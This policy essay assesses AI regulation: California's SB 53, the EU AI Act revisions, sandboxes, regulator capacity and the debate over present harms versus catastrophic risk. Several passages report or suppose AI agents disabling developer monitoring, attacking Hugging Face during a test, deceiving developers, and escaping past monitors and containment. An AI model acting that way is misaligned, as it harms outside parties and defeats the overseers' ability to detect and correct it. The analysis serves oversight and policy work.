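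This is a revision in response to evidence, and it would restore much of the "verify" half of the policy. But it depended on an attack that had an outside victim and made headlines. If an agent had disabled its developer's monitoring and hurt nobody, a revision would have been less likely, since the public might never have heard about the incident.

### Can California rely on federal reporting rules?

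SB 53's equivalence clause also helps keep the law current without amendment. It lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal reporting standard that developers can follow instead of California's, so California benefits when federal agencies improve that standard. The office must revoke the designation if the agencies weaken the standard too far, according to the text on CounselStack.

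The federal standard does not have to require that reports go to California, so the state could stop learning of incidents that are now reported to it. The federal practices published in October 2026 define a control incident more broadly than California's triggers do, but they set no legal deadline, so the office would struggle to call them equivalent to a rule with a 15-day limit.

### Why did the EU revise the AI Act?

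The Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start. It delayed those duties by 16 months for listed uses such as hiring, and delayed the duties for AI in regulated products by 12 months, to August 2028.

According to the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus's formal name, the European Union delayed the duties because the technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late, and so were the national bodies that would supervise them. These reasons are not evidence that AI in hiring or medicine had turned out safer than lawmakers thought.

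The European Commission had proposed a more adaptive solution in November 2025, linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support. It also proposed latest possible start dates, which became the fixed dates in the final law. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* says the change gives businesses more certainty, but that the duties will now apply whether or not the standards are ready.

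Fixed dates seem better here, even though they are less adaptive. Companies' own experts help write technical standards, so a duty that waits for a standard gives some of the people writing it a reason to delay. The EU could still postpone the duties a second time if the standards are late again.

The Omnibus also made the AI Act stricter. It banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material and "nudification" apps, which use AI to make realistic sexual images of real people without their consent. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the start date. Paul, Weiss connect the ban with investigations by the Commission and by British and Irish regulators into sexualised images, such as those made with X's Grok tool. The start date is about eleven months after the outcry over Grok's images around the start of the year,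 which is quick for EU legislation.

| Change in the Omnibus | Direction | What seems to have driven it |
|---|---|---|
| Later start for high-risk duties | Looser | Late standards and national bodies |
| Companies must support staff's AI literacy, where before they had to ensure it | Looser | Complaints about the burden, especially on small companies |
| Narrower definition of a "safety component" | Looser | Worry that the old wording covered harmless features |
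| Registration kept for systems that providers judge not to be high-risk | Simpler, but the Commission had wanted to drop it | Objections from EU data protection bodies |
| Bans on nudification and child sexual abuse material | Stricter | Visible harm and public anger |

Evidence and pressure are hard to separate in the last row, because the harm caused the anger, but easier to separate for AI literacy. The preamble mentions data showing that the old duty was a burden, but it gives no figures and no evidence on whether the duty had made staff more competent.

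Under the nudification ban, a provider whose system was not built to make nudified images can still break the law if the system foreseeably and reproducibly makes them and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work. The duty should therefore get stricter as filters improve, without new legislation. However, providers cannot be sure in advance which filters are good enough.

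Some critics wanted the Omnibus to go further. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". On this view, the EU should have reconsidered the duties instead of using its revision to gain time.

### Do regulatory sandboxes work?

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the best-known regulatory sandbox in 2016. It lets financial firms test new products on a limited number of real customers while the regulator watches. According to its *Regulatory Sandbox Lessons Learned Report* (2017), the FCA accepted 50 of 146 applicants in the first two rounds, and 41 of them went on to test. About 90% of the firms that finished testing in the first round continued towards a wider launch. However, the FCA had picked promising firms, and many of them might have launched without the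 sandbox.

*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020), a study for the Bank for International Settlements, addressed part of this problem by comparing firms that entered the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) sandbox with similar firms that never did, and early entrants with later ones. Entry increased the capital a firm raised by about 15%, and its probability of raising any by 50%. The comparison with later entrants is more convincing because the FCA had judged both groups good enough to accept.

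These results show that sandboxes help firms find investors, but not that customers came to less harm or that the FCA wrote better rules because of what it saw, which matters most for adaptive regulation. The Omnibus lets the EU's AI Office run its own sandbox and allows more testing of high-risk systems in real conditions. The parts of its preamble that explain these changes cite no measured results from earlier sandboxes.

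The EU could collect better evidence cheaply. If a sandbox has more qualified applicants than places, the regulator could choose among them by lottery, follow both those admitted and those turned away, and compare how often their products make harmful errors. The regulator could also publish a list of the rules it changed because of what it learned.

Sandboxes will be much less useful for catastrophic risk. Five hundred uses without a dangerous failure would still be compatible with a failure rate of 0.6%, by the 3/*n* rule. A small supervised trial can show that a hiring tool confuses applicants, but it would probably miss a failure that happens once in a million uses.

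### Does revision create uncertainty, invite lobbying or only loosen the rules?

Companies object that they cannot plan around rules that keep changing. A developer might spend a year building a compliance system for a threshold that then moves. Lawmakers can reduce this waste by announcing review dates in advance and giving companies time to adapt. The EU's experience suggests that rules without a good plan for revision are no more predictable than rules with one. Companies that prepared for the August 2026 deadline paid for work they did not yet need, while those that bet on a delay saved money. If that happens often, fewer companies will prepare on time.

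Lobbying is a harder problem, because every review gives companies another chance to weaken a rule, and they can afford to take part in every one. CSIS found that the strictest state bills on frontier AI had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Publicity helps a little, and California's Department of Technology has said it may publish the comments it receives with the senders' names. Requiring the reviewing body to publish the evidence for and against each change would be a stronger protection. That requirement would have made it harder to weaken the literacy duty without figures to justify the change.

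Revision can tighten AI rules as well as loosen them, though the record explains why people believe it only loosens them. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both became weaker before they passed, and Colorado repealed its original AI law before it took effect. The EU's new bans tighten the rules, as would California's recommendations, which are not yet law. In these cases, lawmakers tightened rules after harm the public could see and loosened them after complaints about cost. A rule against a catastrophe that has never happened will keep attracting complaints without producing visible harm, so it may need more protection from revision than a rule about everyday products.

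California's recommendations have already led to bills. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), lawmakers introduced one on 7 December 2026 that would have state-assigned evaluators oversee large frontier developers and let the Office of Emergency Services suspend a model's training, use or release. Another would let the office limit the computing power developers use for frontier AI research. But a bipartisan draft in Congress, not yet formally introduced, would override state laws on AI model development for three years. If it passed as written, California might be unable to apply what it learned in 2026 until about 2030.

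## Do the responsible bodies have the people, access and powers they need?

If California passes the bill that would let its Office of Emergency Services suspend a model, the office will need people who can judge when to use that power. Reporting, testing and updates to the rules also depend on public bodies. Their work falls into six functions.

| Function | People | Legal power | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
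| Receiving reports | Staff on call for 24-hour notices | A duty on companies to report | A secure portal |
| Triage | Analysts who can recognise a new kind of failure | The right to ask follow-up questions | Little |
| Investigation | Engineers who can read agents' logs, and lawyers | The right to demand records and interview staff | Enough to search the logs and rerun the model |
| Testing | Researchers who can design tests, and experts in fields such as biology | Access to the model, including before release and without its safeguards | A great deal |
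| Enforcement | Lawyers, and engineers who can explain the evidence to a judge | Fines, and orders to fix or withdraw a model | Little |
| Sharing lessons | People who can judge what is safe to publish | Permission to pass on confidential information | Little |

Two analysts might be enough for triage if the reporting threshold is sensible, but investigation and testing need larger teams. An office that cannot investigate the reports it receives has to accept the company's explanation, even if it is mistaken. OpenAI's first explanation of the Hugging Face attack, for example, was wrong about why the agents carried it out.

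### Which bodies have what?

| Body | Main role | Can it compel companies? | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Receives reports on the most capable models, tests them and supervises their providers | Yes | More than 125 staff in 2025 |
| EU national authorities | Supervise high-risk systems | Yes, once those duties start | Differs by country |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Receives reports | No, the attorney general enforces the law | Not stated on its reporting page |
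| New York's DIGIT office | Registers developers and receives reports | Partly, but the attorney general seeks the fines | First full-time hire in September 2026 |
| CAISSI, the US centre at NIST | Tests models and writes guidance | No | $10 million a year |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Tests models and does research | No | About $80 million a year |

The EU's AI Office comes closest to combining the people, access and powers needed. It can demand documents and access to a model, and the Commission can fine the provider. But the Office's 125 staff included lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as engineers, and supervising frontier models is only part of its work.

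National authorities have strong legal powers. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, they can examine the data a provider used to train a high-risk system and, in some circumstances, its source code. Article 70 also requires each country to give its authorities enough money and enough staff who understand AI, and to report to the Commission every two years on whether it has done so. The EU postponed the high-risk duties partly because countries were late in setting up these authorities. A government can name an authority while spending almost nothing, so the number of countries that have done so is weak evidence of whether any authority is ready to investigate. If each of the 27 member states needed only five AI specialists, they would need 135 in total, more than the AI Office's whole staff in 2025.

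California routes its AI incident reports through the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, according to Cal OES. The centre already deals with hacking, so it is a sensible place to send a report about stolen model weights. It is a less obvious choice for a report that a model deceived its developer, which calls for someone who can read the model's reasoning and judge whether the deception matters.

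New York is starting later and with almost no staff. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported on 21 September, 102 days before the RAISE Act would take effect, that the state had hired Marc Gilman as deputy director of the office, DIGIT. Gilman is a technology lawyer who had led compliance at an AI security company. The office has to register large developers, receive their incident reports and quarterly risk assessments, and recommend changes to the law. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), it opened its online portal on 10 November, and the first annual report on incidents is not due until 2028, a year after California's.

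A separate team will take companies to court. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) describes ASSET, a new unit in the attorney general's office that will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and provide technical expertise to other investigations. The unit will also handle scams, privacy, children's use of chatbots and intimate deepfakes. These problems produce a steady flow of complaints from identifiable victims, so they could easily take up most of its time.

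National bodies differ greatly in funding. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts CAISSI's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. If both spent half their budgets on computing and other costs, and a tester cost $300,000 a year including overheads, CAISSI could employ about 17 testers and AISI about 133. Most of the leading developers are in the United States, so one would expect CAISSI to have the larger budget.

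More funding does not guarantee competence, though. AISI, the better funded of the two, left internet access on during the July test in which Claude Mythos 5 took actions affecting real people. A public body that tests dangerous models needs its own containment, monitoring and incident plans, much as a developer does.

### Can they hire and keep specialists?

The ordinary US federal pay scale has a maximum just under $200,000 a year. Frontier developers often pay experienced researchers several times as much, partly in shares. Governments can narrow the gap with special allowances, as AISI does for technical staff, and they can offer work that a company cannot, such as testing several competitors' models. Some people will accept a lower salary to do that work, at least for a few years.

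A small team loses much of its capacity when staff stay only briefly. If a third of CAISSI's hypothetical 17 testers left each year, and each replacement took six months to hire and another six to become useful, the centre would always be short about six people's work. Its leadership has been even less stable. ABC News reports that the government fired a newly hired director within days in April 2026, that his replacement resigned after a few months, and that the head of NIST has been acting director since.

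People also move between the companies and the bodies meant to check them. The Carnegie Endowment's report on California's law lists 18 writers and advisers. Ziosi and colleagues disclose that by the time the report appeared, one of the 18 had gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, one to Anthropic and one to OpenAI. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the same small pool of people writes the policy advice, staffs the regulator and works for the companies it regulates.

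Some movement of staff between AI developers and regulators helps. An investigator who has built monitoring tools at a frontier developer knows which logs to ask for and which excuses are implausible. But an official who hopes to work for a company next year may go easy on it this year, perhaps without noticing. A waiting period would reduce that temptation, though a two-year ban on working in the industry would put off many of the engineers a regulator wants. A narrower rule could require officials to wait, say, a year before joining a company they had personally supervised, with pay during that time. Officials should also have to sell any shares in AI developers before they start the job.

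### Who controls access to the models?

The US road safety agency can buy the cars it crash-tests from a dealer. An AI tester can also pay to use a released model, as any customer can. But the tester then gets access only after release, with the model's filters on and no view of its internal states. CAISI and AISI need the developer's cooperation for anything more.

A developer can usually limit testing without refusing access outright. It could offer access for five days instead of thirty, limit the number of queries, or send the model so late that the results arrive after the launch. A testing body that wants access to the next model also has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one. It could protect itself by publishing, for every test, how long it had access, which version it received, and what it asked for but did not get.

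Legal powers help most when a body has staff who know what to demand. Before the EU's AI Office could send formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, someone had to understand the documents the companies had volunteered well enough to see what was missing.

CAISSI has stopped publishing its assessments of how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. According to ABC News, critics of the centre's informal reporting to a White House office fear that officials might alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could happen. A law requiring the centre to publish its results by a fixed date, except for dangerous details, would make it much harder for officials to alter or mute findings, and the centre could still gain prominence and money.

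### Which gaps do practitioners report?

NIST published IR 8621, its account of the May workshop on AI incidents, on 2 November 2026. It covers attacks on AI systems as well as harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. NIST's slides from the workshop, *AI Incident Management*, divide the agency's planned work the same way. NIST can extend existing security practices to cover attacks, but it intends to write new recommendations for misuse and malfunction, concentrating on harm to national security and public safety.

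The workshop prompted work on evidence, information sharing and responsibilities. NIST also wants to update SP 800-61, its main guide to cybersecurity incident response, and to explore new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents.

The participants chose to attend, so these plans reflect what specialists find missing but cannot show which gap does the most damage. Still, basic questions about who does what remained open, which matters because during an incident a hospital, a software vendor and a model developer might each wait for one of the others to act.

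In the nearly six months between the workshop and its report, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and CAISI, the NSA and CISA wrote their voluntary practices on control incidents. These already cover preparation, evidence and notifying the government. But the agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and state only that they "may also apply" to deployers, so the hospital would still lack clear instructions.

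### How prepared are other countries?

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assesses 24 countries for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation. It covers six dimensions: institutions, technical safety and evaluation, verification and compliance, risk monitoring and response, accountability, and international cooperation and capacity building. These are divided into 22 indicators, based on 130 yes-or-no questions. Each country receives one of five grades on each indicator, and the top two grades count as "relatively stable arrangements".

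| Indicator (shortened) | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Identifying and monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
| Safety research and risk modelling | Nearly half |
| Responding to incidents and learning from them | Around 40% |
| Adversarial testing and safety audits | Fewer than 40% |
| Incident reporting and near-miss sharing | Around a quarter |
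| Controls on deployment | About a fifth |

Fewer than 30% of countries, or seven at most, reached the top two grades on incident reporting. Far more countries monitor risks in general than have an established way for companies to report the risks they cause or discover. Countries also did better on written standards than on tasks that need specialist teams, such as adversarial testing. Qiao and colleagues say progress in research and testing is uneven because it depends on skilled people, accumulated tools and sustained funding.

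The assessment relies on public information, and a "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched. A country with a good but confidential reporting channel could therefore score badly. General cybersecurity rules do not count unless they mention AI, so China's one-hour deadline for reporting serious cyber incidents would not count by itself. The cut-off date was 31 August 2026, so the assessment does not cover the American agencies' October practices or DIGIT's first hire.

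A bigger omission is scale. On the question about dedicated funding for AI governance, a country with $10 million would get the same "yes" as one with $80 million. None of the 130 questions measures how many engineers a regulator employs or how long it takes to answer a report. France, Germany and Italy also get credit for EU law that applies directly to them, even though much of its enforcement depends on their national authorities. The researchers did require records of action, such as investigations or exercises, for the questions about implementation, which makes it harder for a country to score well by passing laws alone.

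The graders' affiliations also matter. One of the three leaders, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is at the University of Cambridge, but everyone in the writing group works for a Chinese university or institute or for the conference itself. The contributors include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax, which all develop AI models that a regulator might have to supervise. Qiao and colleagues avoid overall scores and rankings, which removes the most obvious temptation to favour one country. They also publish their grading rules, so another team could repeat the grading. Until another team does, the broad pattern is more trustworthy than any single country's grade.

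### What could strengthen weak bodies?

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft, would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its current funding, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to StateScoop, so the new state offices could lose much of their authority before CAISI had grown enough to replace them.

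*Fees on developers* would give a regulator income that grows with its workload. A fee of 0.1% of revenue on ten companies averaging $10 billion each could raise $100 million. New York's Department of Financial Services, which houses DIGIT, already charges banks and insurers the cost of supervising them. The usual worry is that a regulator grows dependent on the companies that pay it. American drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration since 1992, and they help negotiate the terms every five years, which gives them a chance to ask for something in return. Lawmakers could avoid that by setting the rate in law and giving companies no say in how the regulator spends the money.

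Countries could also share testing centres. If six governments each build the same test of whether a model can help with a biological attack, five of them are probably wasting the time of scarce experts. National testing bodies have already run some tests jointly through an international network. Qiao and colleagues suggest starting with shared methods and joint evaluations, and only gradually accepting one another's results. Caution makes sense because a mistake in a shared test would mislead every government that relied on it. Governments will also want to keep some tests secret, especially those that involve hacking.

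*Accredited outside auditors* would let a small office check more companies than its own staff could. A proposed second version of New York's law would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors and give regulators more power to examine how companies develop models, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). In September, Governor Newsom ordered California officials to speed up the state's own independent auditing system.

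How auditors are chosen and paid could matter more than how they are licensed. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Those auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had a sample of their readings checked. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. An AI audit is harder to check than a chimney reading, so the assignment and payment rules could transfer to AI more easily than the checks. The regulator would still need a few experts of its own to re-examine some audits.

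A *standing investigation board* would need relatively few people. If it investigated 12 serious incidents a year, and four investigators spent three months on each, it would need 12 full-time investigators, who would cost $3.6 million a year at $300,000 each. Its powers and permanence would be harder to secure. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government created in 2022 to study major hacks, could not compel companies to hand over documents, and some of its members worked for technology companies. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese hacks of American telephone companies. Congress could better protect an AI board by establishing it by law, as it did the National Transportation Safety Board, with full-time staff and the right to demand evidence.

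## Does attention to present harms come at the expense of long-run risk?

A board that can investigate only 12 serious incidents a year has to decide whether to prioritize present harms, such as discriminatory hiring tools and chatbots that injure people, or long-run risks, such as models that deceive their developers. People who agree that AI needs more oversight have argued for years about such choices and whether concern for one kind of harm crowds out concern for the other.

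### Which harms should come first?

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Three days later Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the letter ignored harms already under way: the exploitation of workers and mass theft of data, the explosion of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wrote that it is "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse".

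Gebru and colleagues object partly because people who imagine a powerful digital mind may hold the machine responsible for what its builders did. They wanted regulation that makes companies disclose their training data and model designs, and that gives a say to the people AI affects most, such as gig workers and artists. Someone who worried only about extinction could support much of that.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) argues that even a small reduction in existential risk, the risk of extinction or of permanent ruin, has enormous expected value because he counts future people. If Earth could support another 10^16 human lives, cutting the risk by one-millionth of one percentage point (10^-8) would save 100 million lives on average. On this view, present harms are real but much smaller. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes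 an earlier paper in which Bostrom concluded that, for one kind of utilitarian, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

That conclusion assumes that humanity will be fairly safe once it gets past the current danger. If the risk were instead one in six this century and in every later one, humanity could expect to survive about five more centuries, and removing this century's risk entirely would raise that to six. The extra century would be a huge benefit, but far less than 10^16 lives.

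MacAskill and Assadi (2026), who also prioritise the far future, criticise Bostrom's rule in *Against Maxipok*. They think the rule depends on the mistaken assumption that possible futures fall into two widely separated groups. Early decisions, such as which values developers build into powerful AI, could also change the future permanently without causing anything close to a catastrophe.

The case for worrying about catastrophe does not need astronomical numbers, though. The larger a possible harm, the lower the probability at which it deserves attention. A one-in-1,000 yearly chance of an event that killed 10 million people would mean an average of 10,000 deaths a year, all among people now alive or born soon. *Big bang, low bar* uses this sort of reasoning against a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

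### Should governments treat AI as a normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that anyone can supply a probability such as the one in 1,000. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could show this. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and more measurements settled which. Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe vary by orders of magnitude and are not based on similar past events, so Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not use them in cost-benefit calculations.

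This is a good reason to distrust a precise figure, but it does little to justify waiting. Astronomers kept tracking the asteroid while its estimated chance of impact was 2%.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that organisations give AI important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work. A robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly would fail early, and its owner would redesign it. The attack on Hugging Face is a problem for this argument, because OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test. Early trials protect the public only if a system can fail them without harming anyone outside the test.

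Their main proposal is *resilience*, which means preparing society to absorb shocks from any source. To counter AI-written scams, for example, they would improve email filters and browser security instead of trying to build a model that never writes a persuasive email. They also want early warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government, and they expect these to help whichever view of AI turns out to be right.

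Other policies would help under one view and harm under the other. Releasing models openly gives defenders better tools and stops a few companies from gaining too much power, but it could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Restricting powerful models to a few licensed companies has the opposite effects. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore do not expect compromise to work on these policies and recommend cautiously favouring openness for now.

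*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 sequel from the Knight First Amendment Institute, points out that freely downloadable models trail the leading ones by only a few months, so restrictions can gain little time. It also says governments have neglected resilience because it takes legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. This explanation is candid, but it leaves the paper's plan dependent on the kind of government it says the United States lacks.

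AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it safely without first aligning its goals. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, contends that events have disproved, or soon will disprove, some of the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion. Much of this disagreement is about speed, which matters because hospitals and power companies can strengthen their defences over ten years but probably not over six months.

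### Is the division itself a mistake?

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argue that work on present harms and work on long-run risk can support each other. Policies and collaborations set up for today's problems could affect long-term outcomes, and researchers who work on today's problems could use the forecasting and contingency planning of those who study long-run risk.

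*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) shows that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" also cause confusion by mixing four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how far in the future its effects lie, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. A simple hiring tool that entrenched inequality for generations would combine present-day AI with distant effects, so neither label would fit it.

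Prunkl and Whittlestone give an example of two people talking past each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni cited a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon as evidence against Bostrom's warnings, but Bostrom's argument never depended on it arriving soon. They actually disagreed about whether work on the problem today is important and likely to achieve anything.

Experts do not divide neatly into two camps either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 risks worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Of these experts, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% chose centralised power, and 22.1% chose disinformation. If they had chosen at random, about 12.5% would have picked each risk, so even the leading concern was chosen only about twice as often as it would have been by chance. The top five included both familiar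 harms and potentially catastrophic ones.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, suggest that people focused on present harms and people focused on long-run risk make an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law for supporting the same measure for different reasons. A lawyer concerned about discrimination and an engineer concerned about loss of control could both support a requirement to preserve an AI agent's logs without agreeing on which danger is greater.

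Stix and Maas warn that policymakers may dismiss a quarrelling field as a set of interest groups. They contrast a public feud over nanotechnology in 2003 with the scientists who united against missile defences before the 1972 treaty. They also cite the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, but three hand-picked cases cannot prove that unity works. Agreement within the field would also be harder to maintain once lawmakers had to define an incident, because any definition favours some harms over others.

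### Could present harms add up to a catastrophe?

Most writing about existential risk from AI focuses on one decisive event, such as a superintelligent system taking control. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes an alternative, the *accumulative* hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions build up and interact, gradually weakening society's ability to recover until a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

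Her thought experiment is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids. None of these is an existential catastrophe by itself. But if citizens no longer believe their government, it will struggle to organise them during a blackout, and a long blackout will further reduce their trust.

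*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing AI could magnify other existential risks. If that is right, work on disinformation or surveillance is also work on long-run risk, and the two priorities compete much less than supposed.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer Kasirzadeh's accumulative picture to the decisive one, but they think she relies too heavily on attackers, when ordinary commercial pressure could cause much of the damage, and they doubt that the result would be existential. Her hypothesis is also hard to test. She describes critical thresholds beyond which a society could tip into collapse, but leaves locating them to other work. Until those thresholds are located, an advocate could present almost any social problem as a step towards extinction, and nobody could disprove the claim.

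Incident reporting can miss harm that accumulates, because there may be no incident to report. Qiao and colleagues cite an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students, some of whom practised mathematics with an AI tutor that could give them the answers. These students did better while they had the tutor, but after losing it they scored about 17% lower in examinations than students who had never used AI. No single student's result would have looked like an AI failure, so no teacher would have reported one. Researchers found the effect because they had a comparison group, so governments that want to catch this kind of harm need to pay for regular studies as well as collect reports.

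### Do stories about extinction make people care less about present harms?

Researchers have tested part of the factual claim behind the distraction argument. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

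Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not distort the comparison. The table shows the effect of the existential headlines relative to the control group.

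| What participants rated | Earlier study | June study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* (February) | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, if it happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

*Still statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

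Only the −0.42 result supports the distraction argument. After the correction, its P value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 cut-off for significance, and the larger June study did not reproduce it. The June figures imply a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which makes a substantial fall unlikely. In June, every group also considered AI more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

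So a few alarming headlines probably do not make the public care less about bias or job losses, though years of such coverage might have a different effect. Participants can also rate both dangers nine out of ten, while a legislature with time for only one AI bill has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, treats the result as evidence that individuals are not distracted, but leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

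### Do the two concerns compete for money, staff and laws?

Competition between present harms and long-run risk is more plausible for funding, because money can only be spent once. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, calculated that Open Philanthropy had by then granted $196 million for potential risks from AI, not all of them existential. This shows that one funder cared a great deal about the subject. To show that present harms lost funding as a result, someone would have to know what the donors would otherwise have funded, which might have been malaria nets rather than research on biased algorithms.

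The same foundation also gave $55 million to establish CSET, the Georgetown centre which produced one of the main taxonomies of AI harm. At least some money from donors worried about catastrophe has therefore helped fund the study of present harms.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into causal steps and questions each one. In one version, talk of extinction creates hype and investment, which draw attention away from existing harms. But the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the growing fear.

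Some present harms have recently lost official attention at NIST. The White House told the agency to drop misinformation and diversity from its risk framework, and fear of extinction is a poor explanation for that instruction.

Only some staff can work on both present harms and catastrophic risk. An employment lawyer cannot design a test of whether a model helps people make a virus, so moving her from discrimination cases to catastrophic risk would gain little. Engineers who can read an agent's logs are useful for both kinds of work, but in an office like New York's new enforcement unit, everyday complaints about scams and deepfakes will tend to take up their time unless managers reserve some of it for catastrophic risk.

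California's SB 1047 is the clearest case of present harms and long-run risk competing for attention in a law. In 2024 eight members of Congress from California asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill, calling it "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks" and saying that it largely ignored demonstrable harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* reports that Senator Wiener called this "bad-faith whataboutism", and adds that California already had laws on employment discrimination, non-consensual deepfakes and deceptive AI in elections.

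Newsom vetoed the bill. The technology industry had also lobbied hard against it, so nobody can say how much the letter mattered. If the letter did contribute, concern about present harms helped defeat a law sought by people worried about long-run risk. The veto by itself did nothing for victims of discrimination or deepfakes.

### Which tools still work for a catastrophe?

Incident reporting depends on people surviving a failure and correcting its cause. Bostrom's paper *Existential Risks* calls a disaster *endurable* if its victims can recover and *terminal* if it destroys or permanently cripples them. Nobody could revise the rules after a terminal disaster.

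Reports of actual catastrophes are therefore useless as a guide, and their absence is little better. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is a 95% chance that five years will pass without one (0.99 to the power of 5). Suppose a regulator starts out thinking that yearly chances of 1% and 0.1% are equally likely. After five years without a catastrophe, the regulator should still give the 1% figure a probability of about 49%. By the 3/*n* rule, it would take about 300 years without a catastrophe to rule out a 1% yearly chance, which amounts to a 63% chance over one century.

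By contrast, if the hospital's triage tool caused two serious harms a year, the chance of five years without one would be about 1 in 22,000, so such a record would be very strong evidence that the estimate was too high.

A clean record is even less informative for AI, because developers replace their models every few months. A regulator may learn little about the sixth year from five safe years with weaker systems. The risk of human extinction is also hard to judge from the record, because people can only ever observe a record without an extinction.

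Near misses can fill some of the gap, but only if they share causes with the catastrophe. A pharmacy chain that eliminated every misplaced decimal point would learn nothing about stopping a terrorist from using a model to design a pathogen. The attack on Hugging Face is more informative, because a far more capable system could exploit the same weak containment and slow detection to do much greater damage.

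A regulator can also study each step towards a catastrophe separately. Suppose a catastrophe requires an agent to attempt an escape, the monitor to miss the attempt and the containment to fail. If the regulator estimates from incident reports that agents attempt an escape in one run in 100, that monitors miss one attempt in ten and that containment fails against one attempt in 50, the chance of all three is one in 50,000 runs, provided the monitoring and containment failures are independent.

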